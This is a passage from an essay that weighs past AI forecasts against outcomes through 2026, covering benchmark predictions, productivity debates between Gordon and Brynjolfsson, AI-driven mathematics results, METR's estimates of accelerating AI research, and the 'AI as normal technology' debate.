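Brooks chose an easy group to beat. For years he has shown a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, gathered in 2017 and mostly made by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts them all as failures. He uses the same strict definition that he applies to Waymo, and a more lenient judge might pass one or two, but most clearly failed. Companies were still missing such dates in 2025. In October Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November Tesla planned to double its fleet of about 30. Musk had also hoped to start in six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla started in none of them.

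Forecasts by enthusiasts for rival technologies were no more accurate. A 2022 report forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, but they earned nothing.

These misses are fair evidence against trusting people who are selling a product. They are weaker evidence against the advocates of advanced AI, who were mostly different people making different claims. Karnofsky's 10% by 2036 did not depend on when Tesla would launch a taxi service. A better test of the advocates is the forecasting exercise of 2025, in which 421 people, half of them expecting HLMI by 2030, forecast what AI would do by the end of that year. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

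| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
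| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for hacking was badly off. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%. A rise from 24% to 40% is easier to predict than one from 2% to 40%. Even so, the respondents forecast far better than the researchers of 2022 or the superforecasters.

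Revenue grew much faster than respondents expected. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even from the corrected figure it grew by a factor of 4.8. The respondents were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

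Respondents also misjudged one of the dangers. OpenAI rated how much its models could help someone cause a catastrophe, and respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high within the year. Epoch AI ruled that it did. Many respondents had argued that models would not invent a truly new weapon, and they seem to have been right. But they had not expected models to give much useful help to people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach the high rating.

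Advocates also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. The "AI 2027" scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, to 85%, by the middle of 2025. It rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

In 2026 the errors went the other way. In January Ajeya Cotra, who had come third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, made a median forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from under five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that by early March she thought this was clearly too low. METR's figure for public models in November was up to 27 hours, but it was measured on a new and harder set of tasks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not be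 able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that this was wrong, but when she looked again she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### What a good year says about 2050

The persuasion tournament partly tested whether people who were right about 2025 could be trusted about 2050, and it found no support for the idea. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term dangers, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate quarter. Only 38 questions had been settled, many of them on subjects far from AI, so a link may still appear as more are settled. The next large batch is due in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists, to which superforecasters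 gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

The 2025 survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people with different dates for AGI can disagree mainly about what a high benchmark score means. This was true of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027" whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who had argued that AGI was decades away. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of a real job can expect them all to be solved next year and still expect AGI in 2060.

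A result can favour one long-term view over another only if the two views gave it different odds beforehand. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2080, and both gave a 60% chance that a model would pass some test in 2025. The test result would give no reason to prefer either date. By contrast, the experts had thought the Olympiad gold-medal result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should have trusted the experts somewhat more afterwards. But the Olympiad result is evidence about mathematics in the 2020s, and it gives little help in choosing between 2046 and 2060 for advanced AI.

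The same caution applies to Brooks's record. It is good evidence that robots take a long time to get from a demonstration to ordinary homes, and he may well be right that their hands will still be clumsy in 2036. But we can infer little from it about work done entirely on a computer, where software can reach hundreds of millions of people in weeks.

Short-term forecasts bear more directly on long-term forecasts that were based on them. Many participants in the persuasion tournament had argued for late dates partly because they doubted that larger models would keep improving, or thought that the last steps would be very hard. Four surprises in the same direction weaken that argument, and some forecasters have changed their views accordingly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel raised their estimate of AI's importance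 in 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their most common view changed in those nine months from AI mattering about as much as credit cards, a "technology of the decade", to AI mattering about as much as electricity. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts, who had been the less doubtful group in 2022.

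## Has AI changed science and the economy as much as its advocates expected?

Someone could have forecast AI's abilities correctly and still misjudged how much they would matter. The economist Robert Gordon doubted that recent inventions could raise living standards as much as electricity had. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 had changed nearly every part of daily life. Electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics arrived within a few generations, and most of these changes could happen only once. He argued that inventions after 1970 had mostly improved entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

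Gordon supported this with figures for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain. In the United States this growth was about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6% from 1970 to 2014. Computers and the internet brought only about a decade of faster growth, around 2000. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) reports his gloomiest conclusion, that there was little growth before 1800 and might be little in the future.

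Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thought the new technologies were slow to pay off. A research brief he co-wrote for MIT Work of the Future (2020) reports that American productivity grew by more than 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005 and only half as fast afterwards, despite many promising inventions. He argues that a firm adopting a new technology first spends working hours on training, reorganising and writing software. The statistics count those hours as work but omit much of what they produce, so measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, falling before it rises.

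The two economists bet $400 on the question, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace it was "more of a reputational bet" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025). He wins if productivity in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. His bet was fairly bold, since labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to a paper by Chad Syverson for EIG (2026).

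### Could the economy double every three years?

1.8% is tiny compared with what some advocates thought possible. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021) asked in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* whether it might grow by 30% a year this century, which would double it every two or three years.

In the full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson uses a feedback loop to explain why growth sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years. A richer world could feed more people, who produced more goods and had more ideas, which made the world richer still. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI that could do human work would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra machines much faster than into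 extra people.

The main obstacle to explosive growth is the work that AI leaves undone. Suppose AI does half of all work at no cost, people still have to do the other half, and every product needs both. If everyone moves to the remaining half, total output doubles and then stops growing. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in less than three years. If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold, which would take about nine years at the same rate. The real limits would be higher, because people would buy more of whatever AI made cheap. But sustained explosive growth would require AI to do almost all work, including physical work.

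### Dourado's four industries

Eli Dourado, who had called most applications of machine learning "toys" in 2020, was using them himself by 2023 but still doubted that they would make the economy grow faster. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, went through four large industries and asked what was holding each one back:

- **Housing:** Local rules on land use are the main reason that homes in big cities cost so much. The internet had not even broken the hold of American estate agents, who still took nearly 6% of most sale prices.
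- **Energy:** Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a power line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- **Transport:** The United States had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years, and the government opposed cutting even one person from the crew of a freight train.
- **Health:** The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly through what Dourado called industry dysfunction.

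He was sure that AI would disrupt the media, where no regulator has to approve a new product, but media made up perhaps 2% of the world economy.

A reply on LessWrong, under *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, argued that chipmaking alone could become the main source of faster economic growth. This could happen by about 2040 if AI made demand for computer chips grow by 30% a year, and by about 2030 if demand doubled every year.

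Dourado's account of the obstacles has held up well. In June 2025, for example, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flight, a political decision that needed no AI. But the argument depends on the rules staying fixed. If AI produced hundreds of promising drugs that patients could not get, voters might demand faster trials.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Dourado also doubted that a model trained to predict a typical next word could ever produce something far above average. By late 2026 AI was doing so in mathematics. That October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model solved 63% of them fully and special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour for young mathematicians. On average, each result took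 about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them, but at that price OpenAI could afford many failures.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided the early approach, and the company's AI, Claude, did more of the work near the end. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

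A count of solved problems is more informative than one famous proof, which could be a fluke. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the AI results were not mainly easy refutations.

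Few people outside mathematics and computer science have felt any effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of October's results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the gain is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. He does expect practical uses once people, or AI models, have understood the new ideas. In most other sciences, researchers also have to run experiments, so a better idea saves less of the total time. For example, years of trials follow a successful protein design.

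### Research that nobody can mark automatically

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when success is vague or slow to appear. METR's best-known results also come from tasks that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task models could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

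The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the estimated lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the latest result anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

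METR also tried tasks that need judgment, and models did much worse. They designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a similar result from a project that asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

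Even so, AI is already speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's own help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no obstacle that would stop the pace from rising further.

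Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate measures progress on well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest, so progress on tasks that need judgment may have sped up less.

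### Data centres and productivity

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly by increasing demand, through a boom in share prices and the building of data centres. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates, using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, that the spending above its old trend had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

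The effect is small because most of the extra spending went on imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP. The spending came to 1.3% of GDP, and imports made up about one percentage point of that. So the boom in chips that the reply to Dourado predicted has happened, but much of the gain has gone to other countries. Rising share prices also made Americans richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%. But the economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and made it harder to build other things. Factory construction fell by 22% in a year, although Furman does not say how much of that was due to AI.

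The 0.3% is little evidence of how useful AI is, since building empty warehouses would also have raised GDP. The more important question for Gordon and Brynjolfsson is whether people produce more in an hour when they use AI, which Furman's estimate does not measure. He thinks they are starting to, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. Furman calculated that American labour productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). If the bet uses much the same measure, Gordon will win only if growth averages less than about 1.3% a year until the end of 2029. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that firms had entered the rising part of the J, the "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). A colleague notes in *AI-driven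 Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson has not claimed victory.

He could win even if AI contributed little to productivity growth. Gordon and Hassan Sayed attributed the pandemic surge in productivity entirely to businesses whose staff could work from home, according to AEI's *Unhappy 50th anniversary of the Great Stagnation*. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most of the recent rise began before generative AI spread. Furman guessed in July that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity rose by about 14% in that period, so AI would account for about one twenty-eighth of the rise.

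Total factor productivity, the measure Gordon prefers, looks worse for AI than labour productivity does. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity grew by just 0.07% after adjustment for how intensively firms were using their workers and machines, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. This measure is volatile, so one year's figure is weak evidence. Brynjolfsson's J-curve could also explain the low figure, since firms still learning to use AI would look unproductive, but that fits badly with his claim that the harvest has begun.

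The gains are easier to see within particular jobs. Brynjolfsson found that customer service agents who used a language model became as much as 34% more productive. Furman divides companies into three groups: those that have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, the majority that hardly use it, and perhaps 10% that have learned to use it well. If the last group produced a fifth of the economy's output and became 20% more productive, total output would rise by 4%, before subtracting the first group's losses. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

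### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, is the best current case for expecting slow change. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. Unlike most skeptics of the 2010s, they accept that AI will keep improving and may matter as much as electricity, which they also call a normal technology.

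*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people tend to run together. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Then individuals and firms decide to use the product, and finally they change how they work to make the most of it. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan gives the example of people who begin by making simple apps for themselves and may end up with software tailored to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, so doubling the speed of invention may bring its economic effects only slightly sooner.

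Change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its maker tested it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After a failure like this, a hospital will test the next program for a long time, however capable it is.

Scott Alexander made the advocates' two-part reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), and *AI is not normal technology* repeated some of his points a year later with newer evidence. First, AI spreads faster than electricity did, because a doctor or lawyer can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything or waiting for the employer's approval. Second, AI that improves AI needs only one adopter, the company that built it, and that company has every reason to use it at once. By the time hospitals have finished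 testing today's models, the company might have something far more capable.

The economic evidence of 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing quickly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. METR's findings at Anthropic greatly strengthen the advocates' second point, because it concerns what happens inside a laboratory, which slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent.

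Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way toward this point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They also told readers not to take the disappointing release of GPT-5 as support for their view, which did not depend on models failing to improve. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress toward it.

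That exception is a large one, because many advocates expect recursive self-improvement. But Narayanan also argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he may be right even if AI research speeds up enormously. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where slow clinical trials limit the benefits of faster drug discovery. They think researchers should then ask how to make trials faster. Dourado had reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

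### 2027 or 2040

Forecasters sharply shortened their timelines for advanced AI in November 2026. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted such AI within a couple of years, and AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

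Ege Erdil is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on Patel's site later that month, his median date for full automation was 2040. Someone could hold this view and still accept the 2027 forecast, which was for a different event, because full automation would need capable robots as well as AI researchers. Their forecasts for AI that beats human experts at almost everything are easier to compare. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces it before 2029. They still disagree a good deal, but much less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests.

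The new evidence supports some of these forecasts better than others. Patel changed his mind largely because of results in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so those results are a weak guide to fields where computers cannot. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was speeding up research at one company. That estimate is directly relevant to AI research, but hardly relevant to how soon AI could replace a builder or a nurse. The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, made their much later forecasts for AGI in the spring, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

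### Does this count as transformative?

In 2016, Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution. Raising productivity by half a percentage point over several years is far less than that. The start of such a change might not show up in growth statistics, though. Economic historians estimate that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the early decades of the industrial revolution.

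His detailed definition is about what AI can do, and AI is closer to meeting it. AI could meet it by, for example, doing everything human scientists do to develop another technology that later transforms the world. AI now solves problems that the best mathematicians could not, but it failed at choosing and designing research in the tests by METR and by Kapoor's group. It also has not developed, by itself, any technology that has transformed the world.

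Another way is for AI to do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or behind more than half of all wages. The wage threshold is easier to reach, because office work tends to pay better than manual work. But a model that fails half the time at day-long technical tasks still needs someone to check its work, and much of the world's work is physical. By December 2026, no surveillance system, autonomous weapon or other technology built on AI had caused a change as large as the industrial revolution.
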